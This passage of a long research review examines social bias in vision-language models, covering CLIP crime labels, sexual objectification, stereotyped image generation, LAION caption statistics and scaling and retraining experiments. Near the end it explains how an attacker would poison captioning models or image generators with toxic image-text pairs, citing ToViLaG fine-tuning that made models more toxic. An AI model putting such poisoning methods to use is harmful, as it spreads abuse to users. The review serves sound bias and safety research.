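The circle raised the share in nine of the ten comparisons and roughly doubled it for three of the models on real photographs. It also made positive labels rarer on the real photographs. The share of people in COCO labelled honest fell from 22.7% to 1.6% with the first encoder in the table, but only from 26.5% to 13.6% with the last.

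Shtedritski and colleagues guess that CLIP's training data included missing-person reports and police footage in which someone had circled a face. They could not search the full dataset, so they searched YFCC15M, a public collection of openly licensed photographs that they describe as a subset of it. They trained a program to rank about six million of its images by how likely they were to contain a drawn mark, then checked the top 10,000 by eye. They found marks in 70, or about one in 100,000 of the images ranked. The ranking may have missed some, and YFCC15M probably contains less crime reporting than the web as a whole.

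If the guess is right, CLIP learned a strong association from very rare pictures. This would fit the formula for pointwise mutual information, which can give a rare feature a strong link to a word. It would fit less well with Udandarao and colleagues' finding that models learn rare concepts poorly. But the effect could instead come from red circles on warning signs, or any odd mark on a portrait might make "suspicious person" fit a little better. Repeating the test with a blue square, or with a circle next to the person, would help distinguish these explanations.

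### Sexual objectification

Psychologists use the term sexual objectification for treating a person as a body or a collection of body parts. In their experiments, people attribute fewer emotions and thoughts to women pictured this way. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang et al., 2022) tested nine CLIP models for the same pattern. OpenAI trained eight of them on its closed dataset, and the ninth was an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M.

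They used a standard set of photographs of ten white women, each of whom posed with angry, sad and happy expressions, once in a black shirt and once in a black bra. The phrase "angry woman" should fit an angry woman's photograph better than "woman" does. The test asks whether this advantage is smaller when she wears only the bra. For each photograph w, the association score s is its average cosine similarity to texts that name the emotion, A, minus its average similarity to the same texts without the emotion word, B:

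$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}\{\cos(w,a):a\in A\}-\operatorname{mean}\{\cos(w,b):b\in B\}$$

The effect size d compares the photographs with the shirt, X, to those without it, Y:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

A positive d means emotion words fit the clothed women better. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

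For strong expressions of anger, the effect size d was positive in all nine models and statistically significant in seven, where it ranged from 0.70 to 1.37. For strong sadness, it was significant in five models, with values up to 1.61. Happiness showed no consistent pattern, with two significant effects in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. The model trained on LAION-400M had the largest effect for every emotion. ViT-L/14, the type of model in OpenAI's FairFace test, showed no significant effect for anger or sadness.

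A small gap in similarity can produce a large d, because the formula divides the gap by the spread of the scores. For example, if the clothed photographs averaged 0.010, the others averaged 0.005, and the spread were 0.005, d would be 1. With CLIP's usual scale factor, even this small gap would raise the odds of "angry woman" over "woman" by about 65%.

The photographs include no men, so the test can't show whether CLIP would also miss anger in a man without a shirt. Part of the effect may arise because CLIP relies less on the face when the woman isn't wearing a shirt. Wolfe and colleagues mapped the image areas that contributed most to each score, and the maps highlighted only the face when she wore a shirt, but both face and chest when she didn't. The effect carried over to Antarctic Captions, which uses CLIP to write captions. In a test with 1,000 captions per photograph, words for the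 woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she wore only the bra, and words for anger appeared less than once per 1,000 captions.

Another of their experiments did compare women with men. It used ordinary Google Images pictures of scientists, doctors and chief executives, with 20 of each gender per profession. It compared these pictures with texts that named the profession and texts that described someone to kiss or have sex with. The women's pictures were closer to the sexual texts and further from the professional ones than the men's were. The difference was significant in eight of nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science, with effect sizes (d) as high as 1.20. These results are relative, so they don't mean that CLIP would choose a sexual description for a photograph of a female doctor if "doctor" were also on the list.

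The same study found a much larger difference in the images that models generate. For VQGAN-CLIP, an early image generator, a detector flagged up to 73% of the images of teenage girls as sexualised. For an early version of Stable Diffusion, it flagged up to 42%. The rate for boys never passed 9%. Two researchers checked 200 VQGAN-CLIP images of 18-year-olds by hand, and each judged more of them to be sexualised than the detector had.

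CLIP models can also learn the snap judgements that people make about strangers' faces. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues looked for such biases in 43 CLIP models and found evidence of them (*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*).

### A robot and an image generator

An association inside CLIP can affect what a larger system does. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a published robot-control program that uses an unmodified CLIP model to interpret commands. In a simulation, they put two blocks in front of a robot arm, each covered with a passport-style photograph of a different person, and told the robot to pack a certain block into a box. The 62 commands included "the doctor block", "the criminal block" and, for comparison, "the person block". The photographs contained no information about a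 person's job or criminal record, so they gave no valid basis for choosing one face over the other.

Over 1.3 million trials, the robot packed blocks showing women's faces about 40% of the time and men's about 50%. It packed Black women's blocks least often, at a rate 11.7 percentage points below Asian men's. To separate stereotypes from this general tendency, the researchers divided each group's rate by the rate for White men under the same command, then compared that ratio with the one for "the person block". By this measure, the robot chose Black men about 10% more often for "criminal" and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor". It chose women of every group less often for "doctor", and Black and Latina women more often for "homemaker".

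Hundt and colleagues define a malignant stereotype as any statistically significant difference between groups. They ran so many trials that differences of less than one percentage point qualified, so the finding that 27 of 28 pairs of groups differed significantly is a poor measure of how large the problem is. The shift of about 10% for "criminal" is more informative. When a command called for a judgement about a person's character or status, they consider doing nothing the right response. The robot did nothing in a third of trials. They point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100%.

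Stereotypes are easier to see in the output of image generators. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion for photographs of faces and generated 100 images for each description. Although none of these prompts mentioned race, "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, "a poor person" and "a thug" produced dark-skinned faces, and "an attractive person" produced features close to a white ideal, such as blue eyes and pale skin.

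Bianchi and colleagues compared the generated images for ten occupations with US employment statistics. A second model classified 99% of the software developers as white, while 56% of American software developers identify as white. All of the flight attendants looked female, although women hold only a slight majority of those jobs. They call this stereotype amplification. Their figures show that the images are more skewed than the American workforce, but not that they are more skewed than the captioned photographs the model learned from, because online pictures of software developers may themselves be nearly all of white people.

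More specific prompts didn't always help. A request for an Ethiopian man and his car produced a scene of poverty, and adding "wealthy" to such prompts didn't always change the result. OpenAI's DALL-E already had safeguards against stereotypes, but the researchers found stereotypes in its images too. They deliberately chose striking examples to draw attention to the harm, so their results give little indication of how often ordinary prompts produce stereotypes. The results also come from 2022 generators, which developers have since replaced.

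### Assistants after safety training

Developers train chat assistants to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive language. This suppresses slurs and open insults, which are easy to recognise in a single answer. Stereotypes are harder to train away because each answer may be polite and plausible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of answers about different groups.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *VISBIAS*, tested both kinds of behaviour with 700 photographs, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. When asked multiple-choice questions about a person's income, education, politics or religion, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer. LLaVA, an open model, consistently guessed higher incomes for men and assigned religions according to ethnicity. Huang and colleagues count a refusal as an unbiased response.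 That is fair as a judgement of the answer, but a refusal does not show which associations the model has learned.

Requests for help were more revealing. Each model wrote 16 descriptions of every photograph, and the researchers looked for words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for another. Many of these words, such as "beard" and "tie", describe what is visible, but others do not. The models used "doctor" mainly for men and "nurse" mainly for women, although the photographs included equal numbers of male and female doctors and nurses. Midjourney, an image generator that can also describe pictures, used the word "colorism" to describe Black people. The researchers also scored the descriptions for emotional tone and known racial stereotypes. Gemini and Midjourney showed the strongest biases, and descriptions of Middle Eastern and Black people scored worst.

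The models often mentioned race when describing Black and Asian people, but much less often when describing white people. If CLIP's training captions followed the same pattern, CLIP would have learned only a weak link between the phrase "white man" and photos of white men. That could partly explain why it so often gave white faces crime-related labels in OpenAI's test.

In their last test, the researchers showed the models a picture of a partly completed form and asked them to fill in the rest. They measured how much a given entry, such as a particular race, changed the distribution of answers in the other fields. The models rigidly linked some ethnic groups to particular religions. Some such links are statistically accurate for a given country, but an assistant that fills in a form for a real person would still be guessing that person's religion from their ethnicity.

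These commercial models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, found a similar split between open and direct questions in four small open models. They used an image generator to make pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, 60 pictures for each, and a person removed any with visible signs of gender. When the researchers asked what the worker was doing, three of the models almost always gave neutral answers such as "the person is arranging flowers". LLaVA mentioned a gender in a minority of its answers, usually male. The researchers then asked the models to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The table shows how often they answered "male":

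| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |

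The models' answers match the stereotype for firefighters but contradict it for hairdressers and babysitters. The models seem to default to "male" for an unknown person, except in a few jobs, such as nursing, where the association with women is strong enough to override that default. When the researchers asked one model for its reasoning, it described flower shops as "typically associated with women" but still answered "male". The pictures may also have contributed, because the image generator might have given its faceless figures slightly masculine shoulders or clothes that the person checking them didn't notice.

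Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined the models' internal processing. These models divide a picture into patches and pass a list of numbers for each patch through many layers. The researchers converted these lists into a form comparable with the embeddings of words such as "father" and "girl", then scored each patch by whether its 20 nearest words were mostly male or mostly female. For babysitters, the patches leaned female, yet the models answered "male". Averaged over the models, male associations grew stronger from the early layers to the late ones, while female associations peaked partway through and then faded. Changing a worker's clothes from blue to pink considerably weakened the male association. To check their score, the team trained a separate program to recognise gender from the same internal numbers. Its results on the ambiguous pictures correlated moderately with the score,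 at 0.52. The score therefore seems to measure something real, though an error in converting the numbers could still distort it.

### What forced-choice tests can show

Making a model choose from a set of answers can reveal an association that neutral descriptions and refusals hide. But this measures only which of those answers the model ranks highest, not how often it would bring up the subject unprompted. For example, the Qwen models called nearly nine in ten faceless hairdressers male when they had to choose, but called none of them male when they could answer freely.

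The size of a forced-choice rate also depends heavily on the list of labels. A third of the labels in OpenAI's FairFace test were degrading, so choosing at random would have given about a third of all faces a degrading label, close to the actual rate for Black, White and Indian faces. The first encoder in the red-circle study gave a crime-related label to 63.9% of unmarked computer-generated faces, none of which showed a real person. Such a figure doesn't estimate how often CLIP would call people criminals in practice. Differences between groups or conditions are more informative, because the same list is used for each.

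When a model responds differently to pictures of men and women, it may be responding to neckties or kitchens rather than to gender. In everyday photographs, men and women tend to appear in different places and with different objects. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, trained a simple program to guess a person's gender using only a list of the objects in the picture. It was right 71% to 81% of the time on four widely used test sets, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

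To find out how much this matters, they asked assistants questions such as "Is this person selfish?", with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the possible answers. The bias score is the share of men's pictures that get a "yes" minus the share of women's pictures that do. They then altered the photographs without hiding anyone's gender and calculated the relative change in the score:

$$\Delta=100\times\left|\frac{M_{\text{original}}-M_{\text{altered}}}{M_{\text{original}}}\right|$$

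Masking a tenth of the objects changed the bias score, M, by 20% on average for the assistant LLaVA-OneVision. Faintly blurring the background changed the same model's score by 166% on one test set but only 16% on another. A different test, used for CLIP models, measured the balance of men and women in image searches, and the same blur changed those scores by up to 43%. Changing the brightness, which has little to do with gender in most of these test sets, usually had a small effect. Masking objects could also change how the models ranked on bias, and in one comparison it moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased.

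The largest percentages can reflect small absolute changes, because Δ is relative to scores that can be very small. A gap that grew from 1 to 2.66 percentage points would be a 166% change. Hirota and colleagues excluded only gaps below half a percentage point.

They conclude that current benchmarks often measure a model's response to context rather than gender bias. This distinction matters when tracing a bias to captions about women, because the model may have learned something about kitchens instead. It makes no difference to a woman whom an assistant underrates because her photograph shows a kitchen. The red-circle study is much less exposed to this objection, since it compares each picture with itself. The same is true of the child label in OpenAI's test, where the photographs stayed the same and only the list of labels changed.

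Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a test set in which gender is unrelated to everything else, since nobody can label and balance every colour and background. They recommend publishing each bias score together with its average Δ. In their example, a model with a score of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. But if the second model's score rose by half, it would reach only 0.045, the same as the first model's score after a 10% fall. They also suggest combining the two numbers as

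$$\beta=\text{bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$$

where α is a weight for stability that the user chooses. With Δ written as a fraction, the first model comes out ahead only if α is greater than 2.

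## How much of a model's bias comes from its captions?

If captions cause harmful associations, a trained model should link each group of people with the words that captions use mainly for that group. Testing this requires knowing who appears in each picture. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used software to label the people in almost all of that dataset's images, then compared the labeled data with models trained on the same or similar data. The captions predicted the models' gender bias well. The evidence on race is mixed, and no comparison so far isolates the effect of openly toxic captions.

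### Who appears beside crime words

A detection program found about 277 million people in the images. Girrbach and colleagues discarded detections less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left about 200 million people in 107.5 million images. They had three vision-language models label the perceived gender and race of people in several million examples, kept the examples on which the models agreed, and trained two faster classifiers on them. The gender classifier matched human labels 95% of the time on one outside dataset and 90% on another. The race classifier matched the three models' agreed labels 87% of the time, so it makes more mistakes and may share the models' biases.

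By these labels, 42% of the people were men and 35% were women. About 28% were White, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifier found no clear sign of race for more than half of the people.

The team then expanded a list of crime words from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) to 63 entries, including "thief", "fraud", "arrest" and "terrorist". They collected every image whose caption contained one of these words. If a group makes up a share p of the whole dataset and a share q of these images, its relative change is

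$$\Delta=\frac{q}{p}-1$$

| Perceived group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people appear beside crime words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would suggest. In absolute numbers, about twice as many of the pictures with crime words show white people as Black people, because the dataset has many more white people.

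When a caption contains a crime word, the person in the picture may be a judge, a police officer or a victim rather than the accused. Some words on the list, such as "battery" and "assassin", also appear in captions about phones and video games. But the contrastive loss trains the model to associate the word with the picture in all these cases.

Girrbach and colleagues also measured the captions' sentiment with VADER, a program that scores text by its positive and negative words. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Captions for Middle Eastern people had the highest negative share, at 40%.

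### Predicting gender bias from the captions

To link the dataset to the models, the team used about 2,600 words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images whose captions contained it and which showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. This is the dataset's bias for that word. They measured a CLIP model's bias for the word c as

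$$d(c)=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{women}}(c)-\bar{s}_{\text{men}}(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{women}}(c)$ is the word's average cosine similarity to a set of pictures of women, $\bar{s}_{\text{men}}(c)$ is the same average for pictures of men, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of its similarities to all these pictures. A positive value means the word is closer to the pictures of women. For Stable Diffusion, they generated pictures for each word until 100 clearly showed one man or one woman, up to a limit of 500, and used the share of these that showed a woman as the measure.

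They then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's bias from the dataset's. The quality of the fit is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c\big(d(c)-\hat d(c)\big)^2}{\sum_c\big(d(c)-\bar d\,\big)^2}$$

where $\hat d(c)$ is the line's prediction and $\bar d$ the average over all words. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 when the test pictures also came from that dataset, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other picture collections. Two versions of Stable Diffusion gave 0.64 and 0.63. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that direct co-occurrence in the data linearly explains 60–70% of gender bias in these models.

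The 60–70% figure refers to differences between words, not to the share of harm that captions cause or that better captions would remove. Even with an R² of 0.64, the line's typical error is 60% as large as the error from guessing the average for every word, because √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. R² also doesn't measure the overall strength of the bias. The line would fit just as well if training doubled every association or moved every word closer to men by the same amount.

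The unexplained part may include amplification during training and indirect links between words. Some of it is probably measurement noise, since a word needed only 100 captions to qualify.

A good fit also doesn't show that the captions caused the bias. The people who write captions and the people who choose the pictures belong to the same society, so a model could learn to associate nurses with women from captions, from other texts or from which photographs are on the web. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, yet counts from LAION-400M predicted its bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. The counts may therefore reflect patterns across the web, and changing one dataset's captions might affect a model's bias less than the correlation suggests.

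The same analysis was inconclusive for race, because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not white. The +206% figure for Middle Eastern people therefore describes the dataset, and the regression doesn't show how much models reproduce it.

Captions also affect what models learn about objects. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP models trained on LAION-400M were more accurate on pairs of concepts with high pointwise mutual information in the captions. The chat assistant LLaVA tended to answer "Yes" to questions about concepts that often occur together, whether or not that was correct.

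### The same architecture with more data

A more direct test keeps the model's architecture fixed and changes the dataset. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, did this with 14 CLIP models trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en. They used the Chicago Face Database, which has photographs of 597 volunteers who chose their own race and gender labels. Everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt under the same lighting. The label list contained OpenAI's three crime labels, its four non-human labels and "human being".

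Scores for the non-human labels were close to zero throughout and fell further with the larger dataset. The probability of "criminal" changed in opposite directions for large and small models:

| Image encoder | Black men | Latino men | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (larger) | +65% | +69% | +37.5% |
| ViT-B (smaller) | −20% | −47% | −33% |

The larger and smaller models trained on the same two datasets, but the "criminal" label became less common in the smaller models when they trained on LAION-2B-en. This suggests that the dataset's higher rate of hateful captions isn't enough by itself to make a model call people criminals. Larger models may be better at picking up rare associations, but the experiment doesn't test this. Wolfe and colleagues found something loosely similar in 43 CLIP models, where human-like impressions of invisible traits such as trustworthiness appeared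 only in models trained on the largest dataset. An earlier audit by Birhane and colleagues, from 2023, examined only the larger architecture, so it could not have revealed the fall in the smaller models.

The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. Only four of the 14 trained on the larger dataset, and some of the others are snapshots of a single training run, saved after successive passes through the data. The rises of 65% and 69% depend on a single large model trained on LAION-2B-en. That model also trained for longer, on about 32 billion examples according to its name in OpenCLIP, the public collection it comes from, compared with about 13 billion for 32 passes through LAION-400M. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that batch size and the number of passes probably affected the results. They also warn that a different list of labels, or a synonym for "human being", could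 easily reverse them.

The standardised photographs rule out backgrounds and clothing as explanations, which Hirota and colleagues found to be a serious problem in other tests. But the set is small and includes, for example, only 52 Asian men. Front-facing portraits of people in matching T-shirts also look somewhat like police photographs, which may make models more likely to choose "criminal" for everyone. One small model, trained on LAION-400M, chose that label for nearly all of the Black men. In preliminary checks, the researchers found that the label correlated with how wide a face was for its height and how prominent the cheekbones were, so some of the differences between groups may come from the particular faces in the set.

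Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, made a similar comparison with FairFace. They measured skew as the average relative gap between groups, so if a model gives a crime label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the gap is 0.5. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised the racial skew in crime labels from 2.76 to 4.02 for the larger encoder and lowered it from 1.64 to 1.30 for the smaller one. This matches the pattern in the Chicago faces. On a second set of pictures, showing people in offices, laboratories and other scenes, the skew rose for both encoders.

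The share of FairFace pictures with a crime label stayed at 3% for the larger encoder and fell from 6% to 5% for the smaller one. When so few pictures get the label, small changes can produce large relative gaps.

The same study compared OpenAI's closed dataset with LAION-400M, which is about the same size. With the larger encoder, training on LAION-400M produced a higher gender skew in crime labels on FairFace (2.18 against 0.23) and a lower racial skew (2.76 against 5.28). The abstract reports the reverse, so the direction of each effect is uncertain, but the source of the data clearly made a large difference.

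### Filtering for performance

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, looked for the same effect across 131 CLIP models, 26 datasets and 55 architectures. They ran 26 tests on each model. Each test measures whether one set of embeddings lies closer to pleasant words or pictures than another set does, and gives an effect size d. The comparisons were white and Black Americans, women and men, young and old people, flowers and insects, and musical instruments and weapons. They then estimated how d depends on a model's design and training data:

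$$d=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\,\text{architecture}+\beta_3\,\text{dataset}+\beta_4\log(\text{dataset size})+\text{test effects}+\varepsilon$$

Of these factors, only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. Compared with training on CC12M, whose developers had replaced people's names with the word "person", training on LAION raised d by 0.333 on average and training on OpenAI's data raised it by 0.351. The largest increase was 0.608, for DFN, a family of datasets whose developers use a neural network to choose the image-caption pairs that should produce the most capable models. Ghate and colleagues suggest that such filters raise bias because nobody designed them to represent groups fairly.

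Part of the increase may occur just because models trained on well-filtered data learn more of everything. Nearly a third of the tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, and a model that associates flowers with pleasant things more than it does insects has learned something harmless about how people write. The link between better performance and more bias was also strongest on these tests, where the correlation between d and a model's performance on other tasks was 0.56 for flowers and insects and 0.78 for instruments and weapons. For race and age, most correlations were not significant. For gender, they were negative in two settings, meaning that better models linked women with pleasant things less strongly.

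The finding that model size has no effect may be consistent with the results for the Chicago faces. The equation above has no term for the interaction between model size and dataset size, so if more data raises bias in large models and lowers it in small ones, the two effects can cancel out in the average.

Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, studied 194 models and also found that training data mattered more consistently than model size. They used a different measure, though, which was a model's accuracy on the group it does worst on when misleading cues are present. Models trained on curated datasets scored up to 25% higher than those trained on uncurated datasets of similar size. Filtering may help a model recognise what is in a picture but also strengthen the connotations the model attaches to it.

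### Amplification

A model might also exaggerate the patterns in its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this with Stable Diffusion and 62 occupations. They compared G, the percentage of women in generated pictures of an occupation, with T, the percentage of women in LAION's pictures whose captions mention it. Amplification is the difference in distance from an even split:

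$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. A averaged 12.57 points over all occupations and four prompts, which suggests that the model makes stereotypes considerably stronger.

Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers counted only training pictures whose captions, like the prompts, didn't mention gender. Captions often mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of pictures of female mechanics had captions that mentioned gender, compared with only 30% for male mechanics. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, and among the engineers whose captions didn't either, only 10% were women.

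| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without words for gender | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the prompt and without words for gender | 4.35 |

When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. For captions without gender words, it was 2.05 points. The second figure is fairer, because a prompt for a "female mechanic" practically determines the gender shown in the image.

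Stable Diffusion therefore seems mostly to reproduce the gender balance of training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. The averages exclude occupations that leaned towards one gender in training and the other in the output, so they may not apply to those occupations. Small changes of wording also had large effects. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. A model with a low amplification score can still produce a man nine times out of ten when someone asks for an engineer.

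### White faces and crime labels

The caption counts explain one of the best-known results poorly. In Agarwal and colleagues' FairFace test, CLIP gave crime-related labels to White faces more often than to faces of any other group, yet white people appear beside crime words in LAION-400M 22% less often than expected. Across the seven racial groups, the rank correlation between the two sets of figures is −0.04, so the caption counts are almost no help in predicting CLIP's ranking of the groups.

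The figures are hard to compare, partly because they come from different datasets. OpenAI trained CLIP on its own closed collection, whose captions may have applied crime words to different people.

The label list probably matters more, because "white man" would be less likely to outscore the crime labels if captions seldom mention that someone is white. In LAION-400M, the topics most typical of white women included pregnancy and flowers, which Girrbach and colleagues take as a sign that white people are the default in the dataset.

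The Chicago faces offer a partial test, because that label list had no racial terms. The larger models chose "criminal" for 77% of Black faces, 71% of Latin faces, 61% of White faces and 28% of Asian faces. White faces no longer had the highest rate, as the explanation predicts, but the models and photographs were also different. The counts still don't explain why the models chose "criminal" for White faces more than twice as often as for Asian faces, because white and East Asian people appear beside crime words equally rarely, relative to how often each group appears.

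In a broader test, Ghate and colleagues compared pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words. The pictures of Black Americans were on average slightly closer to the pleasant words than those of white Americans. CLIP models don't seem to rank racial groups the same way in every test. *From Global to Local* (2025) also reports that the social bias measured in CLIP depends on the data used to measure it.

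### Causes outside the caption

Some associations are already present in the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues instructed a vision-language model to write a new, objective description of every person in LAION-400M, then looked for topics that came up unusually often for each group. For Middle Eastern men, these included firearms and the military. This result doesn't depend on the original captions, though the describing model may have added stereotypes. A model trained on neutral captions would still learn to link these men with weapons if most pictures of them on the web showed them as soldiers.

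A model can also link a word to a group of people indirectly. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pilots. Even if a dataset shows male and female pilots equally often, a model might associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The regression on LAION-400M misses these indirect links because it counts only direct links between a word and the people pictured.

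A text-to-image model's text encoder may bring in associations from another dataset. Stable Diffusion reads prompts with a CLIP encoder whose training data is not public, and Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the encoder's influence from that of LAION's captions. In assistants that write text, the language model may instead hide differences between encoders. *From Global to Local* connected different CLIP models to frozen language models and trained the combinations. Their representations became alike, and bias in the original CLIP model had little effect on the bias of the finished system.

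### Retraining experiments

The most convincing test would change only the training data and check whether the model changes. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did this for gender and occupation. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from Google's WebLI dataset, and ran every setting with three random seeds. They trained some models on the original data and others on a version in which occupation did not correlate with gender in either the images or the texts.

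To measure the result, they gave a model pictures of men and women and averaged the difference in the probability it assigned to each of the occupations:

$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\big|p(y\mid\text{man})-p(y\mid\text{woman})\big|$$

This difference grew during training on the original data, and balanced data reduced it. In models that switched from one version of the data to the other partway through training, bias depended on how much of the training had used balanced data, regardless of which version came last. This dependence on the amount of balanced data is hard to explain unless the data cause at least part of the association.

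The results for indirect links were less clear. When the team also tried removing correlations between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases, models became less likely to favour "man" over "woman" for pictures without any sign of gender. But the effect on occupations weakened, probably because the software could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

The experiment changed which pairs the models saw, so it altered images and captions together. To isolate the effect of toxic captions, researchers would have to train models on the same images in the same order, replacing the toxic captions with neutral ones in one version. They would also need a version with an equal number of harmless captions rewritten, since new wording alone could affect a model. They would have to test several label lists and at least two model sizes, because large and small encoders gave opposite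 results. To study race, they would need a dataset with many more people who are not white.

The effect might still be hard to detect. If detectors flag about 0.3% of captions, a billion image-caption pairs contain roughly three million flagged captions, spread over many groups and subjects, and some of these are harmless. Removing the flagged captions could change a model less than changing the random seed does, so researchers might need to repeat the training many times. No published experiment on the scale of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' seems to have done this, and theirs covered neither race nor toxic text.

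## Does adding toxic pairs make a model more toxic in general?

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct experiment on this question in *ToViLaG*. They took six finished vision-language models and trained them a little further (fine-tuned them) on image-text pairs, 1% to 10% of which were toxic. The models became more toxic, though some changed much less than others. All six are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. Most of the later evidence comes from text-only chatbots.

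### Toxic text, toxic images or both

A captioning model learns to produce the text in each training pair, so an attacker who wanted to make it abusive would put toxic text on ordinary images. An image generator learns to produce the picture, so an attacker who wanted toxic pictures would pair toxic images with ordinary text. Wang and colleagues call both kinds of pair mono-toxic, because only one side is toxic. In co-toxic pairs, both the image and the text are toxic.

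The obscene caption that Birhane and colleagues found on a stock photograph of a gorilla is therefore mainly a danger to captioning models. An image generator trained on it would learn to produce a harmless picture of a gorilla when given an obscene prompt. But if the photograph showed a person, the generator could learn whom to draw when someone types the insult.

The ToViLaG dataset has about 32,000 toxic texts and 21,559 toxic images. The researchers found 570 toxic captions in COCO and 4,286 in CC12M, two existing caption datasets, and made most of the rest by using software to turn harmless captions into toxic ones. They defined toxic text by its score from Perspective API, a Google service that rates comments. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop on 31 December 2026, after which researchers won't be able to score new captions on the same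 scale.

The toxic images are pornographic, bloody or violent. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each type in generated pictures, with accuracies between 92% and 99% on their own data. They trained the violence classifier on pictures of protests and pictures of other things, so it may count a peaceful march as violent.

### Toxicity Probability and WInToRe

Toxicity Probability, or TP, comes from *RealToxicityPrompts*, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) being a test of text-only language models. A model produces K outputs for each of N inputs, and a classifier gives each output y a toxicity score P_T between 0 and 1. TP is the share of inputs for which at least one output scores above a threshold τ, usually 0.5:

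$$\mathrm{TP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\max_{k}P_T(y_{i,k})>\tau\right]$$

TP therefore rises with the number of attempts per picture. If every caption had a 5% chance of being toxic, TP would be 5% with one attempt and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with ten.

Wang and colleagues designed a second measure, WInToRe, which counts every output and also considers how toxic the input was. It uses M thresholds in place of one. If I(τ) is the share of inputs that score above a threshold τ, and O(τ) is the share of all outputs that do, then

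$$\mathrm{WInToRe}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[I(\tau_m)-O(\tau_m)\big]$$

WInToRe averages the gap between the two shares over all thresholds. It ranges from −1 to 1, or −100% to 100%, and a higher score means a less toxic model.

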